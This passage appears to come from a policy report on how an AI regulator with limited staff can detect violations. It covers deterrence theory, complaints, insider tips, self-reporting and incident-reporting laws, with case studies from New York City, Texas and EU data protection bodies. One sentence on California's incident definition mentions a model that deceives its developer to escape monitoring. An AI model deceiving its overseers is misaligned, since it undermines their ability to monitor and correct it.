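Bond and Hagerty model a regulator that can investigate only one of two offenders and sees an imperfect signal of what each did. They find that its best rule is to investigate whichever looks worse. They also find that when violations are already widespread, there is always some reduction in the penalty for moderate offences that does more good than harm, because it gives offenders a reason to avoid severe ones. When violations are rare, the reduction may do more harm than good, because it makes moderate offences more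 tempting to firms that would otherwise comply.

### One visit can uncover many kinds of violation

Hours of work can also differ in how many rules they help to enforce. Shavell's *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991) distinguishes specific effort, which aims to catch people who commit one type of harmful act, from general effort, which raises the chance of catching people who commit any of a range of acts. Police patrol is an example of general effort, because an officer on the beat may come across a burglar or a vandal.

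A visit to an AI developer can also cover several subjects at once. Wilson Sonsini advises providers of general-purpose models to have four things ready: technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the riskiest models, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. If one visit takes 200 hours and covers all eight subjects, each subject takes an average of 25 hours. Investigating a copyright complaint might take 100 hours and cover only one subject.

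General effort gives the regulator another reason to make fines rise with harm. If all effort were specific, Shavell's model would again favour extreme sanctions for every act. With general effort, every violation has the same probability of detection, which the regulator has to keep high enough to deter the worst ones. At that probability, a small violation doesn't need an extreme fine. Broad inspections also look more worthwhile when the regulator counts their effect on all violations instead of one at a time.

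Proactive work is not always general, though. A test of whether a model helps with making a weapon reveals nothing about the developer's copyright policy. Reactive work is sometimes general, since an inspector who visits about one complaint can also look at other records if the law permits it.

Making more inspections can also mean making each one less thorough. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, considers firms that can influence how easy they are to inspect. More thorough inspections push them towards more transparent technologies, but more frequent inspections may push them towards less transparent ones, and can even worsen their environmental performance. The same could happen with AI developers, because they decide how much of their testing to log and how clearly to organise the records. In that case, a regulator might do better with ten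 careful visits than with forty quick ones.

There may be a case for having different people monitor and investigate. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, find that separating the officials who monitor a firm before an accident from those who investigate afterwards makes an investigation more likely. It also helps to prevent capture, in which officials come to serve the firm they oversee. An official who approved a developer's safeguards might be reluctant to find fault with them later. In a body of 36 people, however, strict separation would make it harder to move staff when reports surge.

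### How well an AI developer fits the theory

The simplest version of Becker's condition counts only the fine, but an AI developer may care more about its reputation. Reputational losses can be added to the penalty. If a public finding would cost the large provider €400 million in lost contracts on top of a €600 million fine, its total loss is €1 billion, and a 3% detection probability is enough to deter the €30 million violation.

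The gain may also be much larger. Suppose the provider thinks releasing a model six months early is worth €2 billion. A €600 million fine couldn't deter that even if detection were certain. The AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn is a stronger threat. If withdrawal wiped out the whole €2 billion, a provider that was caught would lose €2.6 billion including the fine, and a 77% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. That is still very high, but a regulator that is already evaluating a developer's most advanced model might reach it.

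Uncertain rules make the calculation harder for both sides. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongly clearing a violator and wrongly penalising a compliant firm both weaken deterrence. The second error does so because a firm that might pay anyway has less reason to comply. In their formula, a firm violates only if its gain exceeds

(1 − chance of wrongly clearing − chance of wrongly penalising) × chance of examination × fine

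If inspectors wrongly clear 30% of the violators they examine and wrongly penalise 10% of the compliant firms, the first term is 0.6. A 5% chance of examination and a €600 million fine then deter violations that would gain a firm up to €18 million, compared with €30 million if inspectors made no errors. Raising the first term from 0.6 to 0.9 would deter as much as examining 50% more firms, so spending staff hours on expert review or clearer guidance can make sense.

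A vague standard can also make firms too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell find that when inspectors may misjudge how much care a firm has taken, firms often take more than the standard requires to guard against such a mistake. A duty to have "appropriate" safeguards might lead one developer to skimp on them in the hope of a lenient inspector and another to delay a harmless product for months.

Many AI violations are probably mistakes rather than calculated risks, such as a safety filter that fails in Portuguese because the developer never tested it in that language. Penalties can still reduce mistakes by making precautions worth their cost. Suppose a €2 million testing programme lowers the chance of such a violation from 20% to 5%. The programme pays for itself if the expected fine per violation is at least €13.3 million. For the large provider, the maximum fine reaches that threshold at a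 detection probability of about 2.2%. Fines only have this effect if managers know that the risk of a violation exists. When they don't, advice or a test by the regulator is likely to do more than a larger penalty.

Stricter enforcement of disclosure rules reduces selective reporting but also leads firms to search for less information, according to *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2016). An AI developer that has to publish every bad test result may run fewer tests. Requiring the tests would reduce that incentive, but the regulator would then have to check that the developer ran them properly.

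A single calculation also doesn't account for how quickly AI products change. A clean evaluation in March may be a poor guide to the version of a product that customers use in June. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) models a firm whose situation is hidden and changing, and which adjusts its conduct to the monitoring it faces. Under these assumptions, the regulator never learns enough to stop checking.

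No one knows the detection probability exactly, and firms act on what they believe it to be. Polinsky and Shavell warn that these beliefs may lag behind the true probability. If firms take a year or more to notice that it has risen from 10% to 15%, the extra enforcement may deter little in the meantime.

The regulator can't learn much about its own success by counting the violations it finds, either. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) show in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* that this number can first rise and then fall as monitoring increases. Suppose one more of 100 firms complies for each percentage point added to the probability of detection. The regulator then finds nine violations when the probability is 10% and 90 firms violate, and also nine when it is 90% and ten firms violate.

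The theory also applies to incident reports, in which firms report on themselves. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a firm will report its own violation if the fine for doing so is slightly lower than the fine it expects for staying silent. With a 5% detection probability and a €600 million fine, the large provider should prefer to report and pay €29 million. The regulator saves the cost of finding the violation, and the firm may be able to limit the harm sooner. But how much the regulator can charge a firm that reports depends on its ability to find violations without the firm's help. At a detection probability of 1%, the provider would report only if the fine for doing so were below €6 million, and if it thought the regulator would never find out, it would have no financial reason to report.

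## What complaints, insider tips and incident reports reveal and miss

A regulator that relies on reports learns of a violation only after it has harmed someone, and only if that person notices the harm, knows what caused it, knows where to report it and dares to do so. An official then has to understand the report and pass it to the right colleague.

If 70% of the cases that reach each of these six steps get through it, only about 118 of 1,000 violations would lead to a usable report (1,000 × 0.7⁶).

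One very weak step in the reporting process reduces the number of reports more than several fairly good steps do. If only 5% of the people who notice a harm can tell that an AI system caused it, the 118 reports fall to about eight. A perfect hotline would raise that to 12, while doubling the 5% to 10% would raise it to 17.

### Who complains about unpaid wages

Some of the best measurements of how often harm leads to a complaint to a regulator come from wage law. Underpaid workers are better placed to complain than most people harmed by an AI system, because the harm shows up in their pay and they know who their employer is. Even so, few of their cases reach a regulator. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed US workers in shops and restaurants and found that 38% had experienced violations. Among those workers, 26.5% complained to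 anyone, usually a manager, and 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency.

Some of the others may not have needed a regulator, since a manager can correct an honest mistake. But Weil and colleagues attribute the gap between violations and complaints to workers' concerns about retaliation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024), more than 22% of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions for the same reason. The legal scholar Daiquiri Steele therefore proposes regular compliance checks that don't depend on complaints. Union support also seems to help a great deal, since Weil and colleagues associate union membership with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government.

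An older survey of low-wage industries in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York had a similar result. Of the workers who complained, 95.5% did so orally to a supervisor or employer, according to NELP, a US organisation that campaigns for workers' rights (NELP, 2015). A regulator that counts only the complaints in its own files misses nearly all of these.

Complaints are few, and they don't reliably come from the worst workplaces. In a 2005 article, David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared the industries with the most complaints under US wage law to those with the most violations and found little overlap. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* extends the comparison to workplace safety law and finds that compliance explains relatively little of the variation in complaints.

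Galvin, Round and Fine used the same method in San Francisco. In *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement*, they compared minimum wage complaints made to the city's labour office from 2005 to 2018 with violations estimated from a government survey of workers' earnings.

| Industry | Estimated violations per 10,000 workers | Complaints per 10,000 workers | Estimated violations per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
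| Private households | 5,098 | 4 | 1,327 |
| Social assistance | 1,524 | 2 | 811 |
| Food manufacturing | 1,471 | 5 | 293 |
| Construction | 677 | 14 | 49 |
| Restaurants and bars | 2,392 | 80 | 30 |
| Repair and maintenance | 526 | 27 | 19 |

People who work in private households, such as nannies and cleaners, experienced violations at about twice the rate of restaurant workers but complained at a twentieth of the rate. Galvin and colleagues note that industries with high violation rates and few complaints tend to employ many women and immigrants. They also warn that the city's files undercount complaints because some workers complained to state or federal agencies instead.

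The last column can overstate how many violations go unreported, because one complaint can help many people. In a recent year the San Francisco office resolved 278 cases and recovered money for 6,845 workers, or about 25 per case. Those cases also cover other laws, but they suggest that 30 violations per restaurant complaint may be a fairly small gap. A household usually employs only one or two people, so a ratio of 1,327 almost certainly means that the office never hears about most violations in households.

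Galvin and colleagues estimate that even repair work has 19 violations for every complaint. Their figures therefore don't support their description of construction and repair as industries with many "false positives", or complaints without violations. Workers in these industries are more vocal than others, but not necessarily wrong.

The same comparison would help an AI regulator. If a survey found that many lenders and many hospitals used faulty AI systems, but all the complaints were about lenders, staff would know to check hospitals without waiting for complaints. The regulator could also try to help more of the people affected to complain. San Francisco's labour office, for example, spends more than 13% of its budget on community organisations that reach vulnerable workers.

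### What a complaint is worth

The complaints that do arrive can be very informative. *Citizen complaints can be a useful early warning system* (Colmer, Evans and Shimshack, 2023) studied more than 23,000 facilities that Texas regulates under clean air rules, matching complaints from 2003 to 2019 with the state's investigations and violation notices. Investigations associated with a complaint were two to four times more likely to uncover a violation than other investigations, and the violations were more severe on average.

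The state found more violations by following up complaints than through its other work. It seems unlikely that it did so by picking only the most promising complaints, because it followed up most of them. A complaint raised a facility's chance of an investigation over the next two months by nearly 75 percentage points, from a base of less than 3% a month.

If an ordinary investigation takes 60 hours and has a 10% chance of finding a violation, the regulator spends 600 hours per violation found. If an investigation prompted by a complaint takes as long but is two to four times as likely to find one, the regulator spends 150 to 300 hours. Colmer and colleagues make this argument for cases where both kinds of investigation require similar resources. The regulator also has to spend time on complaints it never investigates.

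Colmer and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence in favour of complaints, but it can't show how many violations go unreported. People who live near a plant can often smell or see pollution, while few members of the public have equivalent information about an AI model. Colmer and colleagues also found no evidence that the regulator responded differently to complaints according to race or income, but that doesn't show whether some groups are less likely to complain.

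Complaints can also work by putting pressure on officials. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month experiment across China, where the government automatically collects hourly emissions data from 24,620 major polluting plants. Regulators could already see every recorded violation, yet more than a third of the plants broke the rules in 2019.

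The researchers randomly assigned plants to groups. When a plant in one group violated its pollution limits, volunteers complained publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. For other plants, they sent private complaints with essentially the same wording to the regulator or the firm. Public complaints reduced violations by more than 60% and private ones by about 25%, compared with plants that the volunteers did not complain about. Plants in this comparison group did not pollute more as a result, so regulators apparently did not neglect them to deal with the complaints.

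In another part of the experiment, Buntaine and colleagues added ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the posts, which normally attracted less than one. This raised the probability of an on-site investigation by nearly 65%. The result is encouraging for citizens but slightly worrying for a regulator, because the number of likes doesn't show how much a plant pollutes. Someone who wanted to direct officials towards a rival AI company could easily get ten likes on a complaint. Local officials in China also have strong reasons to avoid public discontent, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

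### People who gain from an error

Some people who know about a violation benefit from it and have little reason to report it. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) studies officials whose superiors supervise them mainly through complaints. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* gives some of Prendergast's examples: a guilty suspect doesn't complain that the police failed to make an arrest, and an unqualified immigrant doesn't hand back a green card. These people report only the errors that hurt them, like the students in Cameron and Gordon's example who dispute only low grades.

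An official can avoid complaints by giving people what they ask for, even when the rules forbid it. Prendergast (2002) concludes in *Consumers and Agency Problems* that feedback from the public improves decisions when the public wants the same outcome as the official's superiors, and can make them worse when it doesn't.

Prendergast's main case is the Los Angeles police, who made complaints easier to file and began investigating all of them in 1998. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. Officers seem to have responded partly by avoiding confrontations, and narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Homicides rose sharply over part of the same period. Prendergast blames the increase on the change in policing, though evidence from one city can't rule out other causes.

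AI companies face a similar temptation. A user who wants instructions for making a toxin may complain if a chatbot refuses, but not if it answers. A regulator that judged developers by the number of complaints about their products would give them a reason to weaken safeguards that irritate users. Prendergast recommends that agencies ignore some legitimate complaints, within reason, and pay more attention where there are noticeably few.

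### Which AI harms people can notice

How well complaints work for AI therefore depends on what the affected person can see.

| Harm | What the affected person sees | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives false information about refunds | The false answer and the lost money | The customer |
| A scammer clones a relative's voice | The call, but not which company's product made the voice | The victim, without naming the developer |
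| A shop's pricing system charges some people more | Their own price | Someone who compares prices |
| A screening tool marks down everyone over fifty | A rejection | An employee of the firm or the vendor |
| A model helps a user plan an attack | Nothing until the attack | The developer, if it monitors use |
| A developer skips a required safety test | Nothing | An employee |

The evidence from Texas is a fair guide to how useful complaints about the refund chatbot would be. The regulator would hear about the harm from the cloned voice but would have to trace the product. Violations involving the prices and the screening tool are harder to detect because they show only when different people's results are compared. An organisation could make that comparison by submitting two hundred matched applications, but a single rejected applicant couldn't.

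In the last two rows, a violation may have no victim when it happens, and a complaint made after an attack comes too late to prevent it. Even when the harm is visible, complaints may come from the wrong groups, as they did in San Francisco.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tested complaint-led enforcement on an AI harm whose cause is hard to see. Its Local Law 144 covers employers who use software to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these employers must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day. The audits don't have to cover age, so the law would not expose a tool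 that rejects everyone over fifty.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The department received two complaints in that time, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

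The Comptroller's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. Only three of their 12 calls went to the right place. Operators sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that its online instructions were unclear.

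These failures can't be the main reason the city received so few complaints. If both complaints came by telephone and only a quarter of calls got through, only about eight people tried to complain in two years, in a city of more than eight million. Most potential complainants must never have called.

One possible reason is that a complaint must, according to the consulting firm Buck, give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer ignored the law would have received no notice, so they would probably not know that a tool existed, let alone its name.

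In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 trained students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers might have been breaking the law, might have used no such tool, or might have decided that their tool fell outside the law. Employers can make that decision themselves because the law applies only if the software carries enough weight in the hiring decision, so two firms could use identical software and have different duties. The students could not tell these cases apart, and an ordinary applicant would be even less able to.

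Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the department had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". She also said that it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In its response to the audit, the department argued that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. The argument about resources is reasonable, but the one about evidence is weak because a regulator that seldom investigates is unlikely to find violations even if they are common.

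The department conducted one review of 32 companies that had published bias audits, using lists from researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the people who did them. If all 17 were real, the department had found about 6% of them.

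By this report's definitions, that review was proactive oversight, and it failed nearly as badly as the hotline. DLA Piper notes that staff didn't follow the department's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The review also covered only companies that had published something, so it couldn't catch an employer that ignored the law entirely.

*Null Compliance* says enforcement depends on complaints because the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation. But Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors concluded the law allows proactive enforcement and the department rarely used it. The auditors are probably right, since the department had already reviewed 32 companies without waiting for a complaint about each. It may still have lacked a strong legal way to make an employer reveal its software.

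The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

The department's approach may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes it as more proactive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

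### Texas and the need for a complaint

In New York, relying on complaints was largely the department's choice, but Texas wrote complaints into its enforcement procedure. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids several uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general alone can enforce most of the Act and must provide an online complaint form. After receiving a complaint of a violation through that form, the attorney general may demand information about the system, including its purpose, training data and safeguards.

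On a literal reading, the attorney general can't use this power without a complaint. The complaint form is also for consumers, meaning Texas residents acting in an individual or household context, and excludes people acting in an employment context. A parent worried about a chatbot clearly qualifies, but an engineer reporting an employer may not, and even a rejected job applicant's eligibility could be disputed.

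The restriction is less severe than it looks, because a single consumer complaint is enough and the complainant doesn't have to prove anything. The Texas attorney general can also investigate deceptive business practices, such as a developer's false claims about its product, under older consumer protection law that doesn't require a complaint. But if a violation involves no deception and no consumer notices it, the attorney general's staff lack the legal power to open an investigation, even if they have the time and expertise.

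### Insider tips

Employees can report some of the violations that customers never see. An engineer at a developer that skips a safety test can know about it firsthand, rather than having to infer the cause from a rejection letter, and may be able to name the documents that prove it. The main obstacle for insiders is fear of reporting.

If 12 people know about the skipped test and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 31%. If the company tells only three people, the chance falls to about 9%. This assumes that the employees decide independently, which they probably don't, because they have the same managers, may hold company shares and can see what happened to the last person who spoke up.

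Lawmakers can encourage more insiders to report. California protects employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks, but only if their jobs include assessing or managing serious safety incidents. It also requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU AI Office has run an online channel for anonymous tips since November 2025. Some laws also pay informants. The US False Claims Act, for example, gives employees a financial incentive to bring cases against employers that defraud the government (Motta and Polo, 2003, *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*).

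An insider can be mistaken or want revenge on a former manager, and the regulator cannot easily ask an anonymous source further questions. But a tip that names a particular test and date is easy to check. Asking the developer for the record of that test might take a few hours, while finding the same problem in a general inspection could take weeks.

### Why self-reporting saves effort

Polinsky and Shavell point out that firms will report their own violations if the penalty for doing so is slightly lower than the fine they expect for staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that offering this lower penalty can save a regulator a great deal of work without weakening deterrence.

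Suppose 50 of 200 firms have broken a rule. A regulator examines 10% of all firms at 200 hours each, so it spends 4,000 hours on 20 examinations and can expect to catch five violators. It then offers any firm that reports itself a fine of just under one tenth of the normal amount, and all 50 violators accept. The regulator now examines 10% of the remaining 150 firms, which takes 3,000 hours. It has learned of 50 violations instead of five and saved 1,000 hours.

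Handling the reports offsets some of the time saved. If each case takes ten hours to process, the 45 additional cases take 450 hours, leaving a net saving of 550 hours. If each case takes more than about 22 hours, self-reporting takes up more of the regulator's time than it saves, although it still reveals more violations.

In this example, all 15 remaining examinations involve firms that did nothing wrong. But if the regulator cancelled them and relied on the reports, no violator would have a reason to report.

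How much work a confession saves also depends on how the regulator detects violations. Kaplow and Shavell point out that police watching a road save little if one driver confesses to speeding, because they still have to watch the others. But when officials know about a harmful act and don't know who committed it, a confession ends the search. An AI regulator that knows criminals are using a stolen model would save a lot of time if the developer it was stolen from came forward.

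Real firms don't always report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for reporting may be too small, that some firms underestimate the penalty or don't realise they have broken a rule, and that others know they are unlikely to be caught. The last group is probably the most worrying for AI, since a developer can judge better than anyone whether outsiders could discover what happened inside its systems.

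### Leniency when resources are limited

Companies can also help after an investigation has begun. Motta and Polo study leniency for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. In their model, an authority divides a fixed budget between opening investigations and proving cases. A company that cooperates pays a reduced fine and gives the authority enough evidence to convict the whole group.

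Leniency can weaken deterrence. Suppose a company faces a €600 million fine, a 10% chance of an investigation and a 40% chance that the authority then proves its case. Once an investigation opens, the company expects to pay €240 million, so it has a reason to accept an offer of €200 million. But if it anticipates that offer before breaking the law, its expected cost falls from €24 million to €20 million, which makes the violation slightly more attractive.

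Motta and Polo find that leniency for companies that confess is still worth offering when an authority lacks the resources to deter cartels outright, because more cartels stop and investigations end sooner. They also find that the offer should remain open after an investigation begins, because companies in their model have no reason to confess before then.

Leniency stops working if an authority has so few resources that it can't credibly threaten to prove its case, according to a footnote in the paper. If the chance of proof in the example were 5% instead of 40%, the company would expect to pay only €30 million and would reject the offer of €200 million. A regulator therefore needs enough capable investigators to win some cases before leniency can save it any work.

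The comparison with AI is also imperfect because cartel members each hold evidence against the others, while a skipped safety test usually involves one developer. Leniency might work better where several firms share responsibility, such as the vendor of a screening tool, the employer that used it and the auditor that approved it.

### What AI developers must report

Several governments now oblige AI developers to report serious incidents instead of leaving it to them.

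| | European Union | California | New York State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Developers of the most computationally intensive models | Large developers of such models |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
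| Who receives the report | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition mostly covers deaths and injuries, for example after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. It would not cover an AI tool that unlawfully rejects thousands of job applicants.

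The EU's definition is wider and includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count. But the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems such as hiring tools is not yet in force. Until it is, a regulator will probably learn about a biased screening tool through a complaint or a tip, if at all.

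Developers subject to these duties also can't report incidents they never discover. California's 15-day reporting deadline, for instance, starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models closely will have more incidents to report than one that barely looks, and officials might mistake the careful company for the dangerous one. Dahm and colleagues found a similar problem with disclosure rules, which can lead firms to search for less information.

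From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives. A low number of reports could mean that serious incidents are rare, but New York City's two complaints are a reason not to assume so. Officials could compare the reports with incidents that journalists, researchers and their own testers find, much as Galvin and colleagues compared complaints with a wage survey. If outsiders keep finding serious incidents that developers should have reported and didn't, the low number is better evidence of underreporting than of safety.

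## How complaint handling uses up a small staff

A regulator that makes it easier for people to report violations also gives its own staff more to read, and even a hopeless complaint takes some of their time. Over a year,

hours on complaints = complaints × (triage time + share pursued × hours per investigation)

Suppose the example body receives 3,000 complaints, spends an hour triaging each one, and pursues 5% of them at 80 hours per investigation. The average complaint then takes five hours (1 + 0.05 × 80), and the total is 15,000 hours, or 28% of the year's 54,000 hours.

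| Complaints | What staff do with them | Hours | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | One hour of triage each, 5% pursued at 80 hours | 15,000 | 28% |
| 9,000 | The same | 45,000 | 83% |
| 9,000 | One hour of triage each, only the best 150 pursued at 80 hours | 21,000 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 20 hours on every complaint | 60,000 | 111% |

If complaints triple and the staff still investigate 5% of them, 9,000 hours, the working year of six people, remain for guidance, management and all inspections and model evaluations. The body can avoid much of this loss by opening 150 investigations, as many as before, which means pursuing 1.7% of complaints. A legal duty to spend 20 hours on every complaint would remove that option. Even 3,000 complaints would then take more hours than the whole staff has.

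The 80-hour figure is an assumption. The US Wage and Hour Division enforces the federal minimum wage and overtime rules. In 2019 it spent 717,606 hours on 24,704 cases under those rules, according to *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2020), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. That is about 29 hours per case, but the average includes many disputes that staff settled by phone. At 29 hours per investigation, 3,000 complaints would take the example body 7,350 hours. An AI investigation probably takes longer than a payroll dispute, since it may require tests of a model.

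### Why backlogs keep growing

If staff can finish 3,000 complaints a year and 3,300 arrive, 300 remain at the end of the first year, 600 at the end of the second and 3,000 after ten years. Someone who complains then will wait a year before an official opens the file, if staff work in order of arrival. The backlog keeps growing as long as arrivals exceed capacity, and it stays the same size when the two are equal. Staff who fall 300 complaints behind in one year could therefore keep up with new complaints in every later year and never clear the backlog.

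Even a slight excess of complaints over what staff can handle can cause a large backlog and long delays, as happened at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, which has about 1,000 staff. According to the ICO's *Data protection complaint handling approach* (2025), a draft impact assessment, complaints rose by 6.5% in 2024/25, to 42,315, while the office couldn't fill its vacancies. Unfinished cases rose from 9,168 to 15,810, and the share of complaints that staff answered within 90 days fell from 85% to 30%. The delays also created more work, because people wrote in to ask for faster treatment or to complain about the wait.

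The ICO expected about 55,000 complaints in 2025/26. It estimated that its existing method, which mostly took complaints in order of arrival, would close 41,900 of them and add 13,100 to the backlog. With stricter triage, it estimated that it could close 51,400, and the backlog would still grow by 3,600. Closing that many under the old method would have taken 29 more staff. At 1,500 hours a year each, that is 4.6 hours per additional complaint, close to the example body's five hours. These figures rely on forecasts by an office that wanted to adopt stricter triage, and the forecasts rest partly on its own tests.

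### The duty to handle every data protection complaint

Data protection authorities have the most experience with a legal duty to respond to complaints. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to handle each complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate", and tell the complainant about progress and the outcome within a reasonable period.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights held 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states for its report *GDPR in practice* (2024). Most interviewees said that they had to respond to every complaint but lacked the time and people to do so. Many authorities therefore put complaints ahead of other tasks, such as advising public bodies. Some interviewees said that their authority couldn't start investigations of risky data processing on its own initiative. They also said that complaints varied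 greatly in seriousness and that some were petty and repetitive.

Officials who want a larger budget have a reason to describe their workload this way, and the agency didn't measure how many hours complaints took. But the workload they describe is what the arithmetic gives when the law protects only the time for complaints.

Larger authorities can sometimes handle complaints and also run their own investigations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025 and concluded 11,734, about 4,400 fewer than it received. In the same year it finished four large inquiries and imposed fines of just over €530 million. Nearly all of that money came from one inquiry that the commission had started on its own initiative, into TikTok's transfers of user data to China. It could not have run that inquiry if all its staff had been working on individual cases.

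The GDPR lets a data protection authority refuse "excessive" requests or charge a fee for them. Austria's authority tried to use this rule against a man who had sent it 77 similar complaints about different companies in about 20 months. At 20 hours each, his complaints would take 1,540 hours, more than a year's work for one official. noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) reports that the authority had capped complaints at two per person a month.

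The EU's Court of Justice rejected this approach in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025). The number of complaints can't make them excessive by itself, since a person may complain often simply because many companies have ignored their requests. The authority has to show that the complainant had an abusive intention, such as paralysing its work by flooding it with complaints. It also can't argue that one person's complaints take time away from everyone else's. The court said that member states must give authorities enough resources to process all complaints, "if necessary by increasing those resources".

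That is a fair answer to who should pay, but it doesn't help an official with 77 files and no new colleagues. In practice, an authority's discretion comes from the words "to the extent appropriate". It can't ignore a valid complaint, but it can decide that a brief examination is enough.

The UK kept these words after leaving the EU, and a 2023 Court of Appeal ruling gave the ICO broad discretion over how far to investigate and what form the outcome takes. The ICO now relies on that discretion much more openly. In a framework published in February 2026, it warned that it may not always investigate a complaint (A&O Shearman, *The ICO publishes its regulatory approach*, 2026).

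### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots can suggest where to complain and write the complaint, and several complaint bodies think this is already bringing them more complaints. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before. It linked the rise to AI tools, and most of the complaints were inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, rose by 54% to 3,490, in part because AI tools suggest the office to people who ask for help (European Ombudsman, 2026).

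Complaints to national and regional authorities have risen similarly. MLex's *AI chatbots drive record data protection complaints, German watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Berlin data protection authority received 8,436 submissions between January and November 2025, about 50% more than before. The authority said chatbots make it more visible and help people write, but also give them false expectations. heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches* reports that complaints in Hesse rose by 58% to 6,070. Ireland's cases rose by 45%, and the commission's chairperson said many complainants had used AI, which made the files longer and more complex.

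None of these bodies has measured how many of the extra complaints exist only because of AI. Hesse's authority also blames the spread of AI systems themselves, whose opaque decisions and false outputs give people more to complain about. Still, so many offices are unlikely to have begun seeing the same pattern at the same time for unrelated reasons.

AI can change every term in the formula. If complaints to the example body rise by half, to 4,500, and longer texts raise triage time to an hour and a half per complaint, triage takes 6,750 hours instead of 3,000, even if the number of complaints worth investigating stays the same. Length is already a problem for some offices. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, but the service called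 AI-written material an emerging risk and "not yet a major operational issue". Its Australian counterpart received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, and told Capital Brief for *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* that some cite legal arguments that don't apply in Australia.

A regulator would be wrong to reject a complaint because it shows signs of AI use. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* tells agencies that AI tools help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. A cleaner who speaks little of the local language might now be able to write to a regulator for the first time, and cleaners and nannies tend to be missing from complaint files.

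Regulators can use AI too. The ICO is exploring automation, and the European Ombudsman, with 75 staff, has a pilot project for routine tasks. But the ombudsman insists that AI should have no part in deciding which complaints are admissible, according to The Brussels Times. People must therefore still check the admissibility of each new complaint, so this work grows with the number of complaints.

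### The AI Office's three channels

The AI Office began accepting complaints just as they became very easy to write. It has three separate channels for complaints, only one of which is open to everyone.

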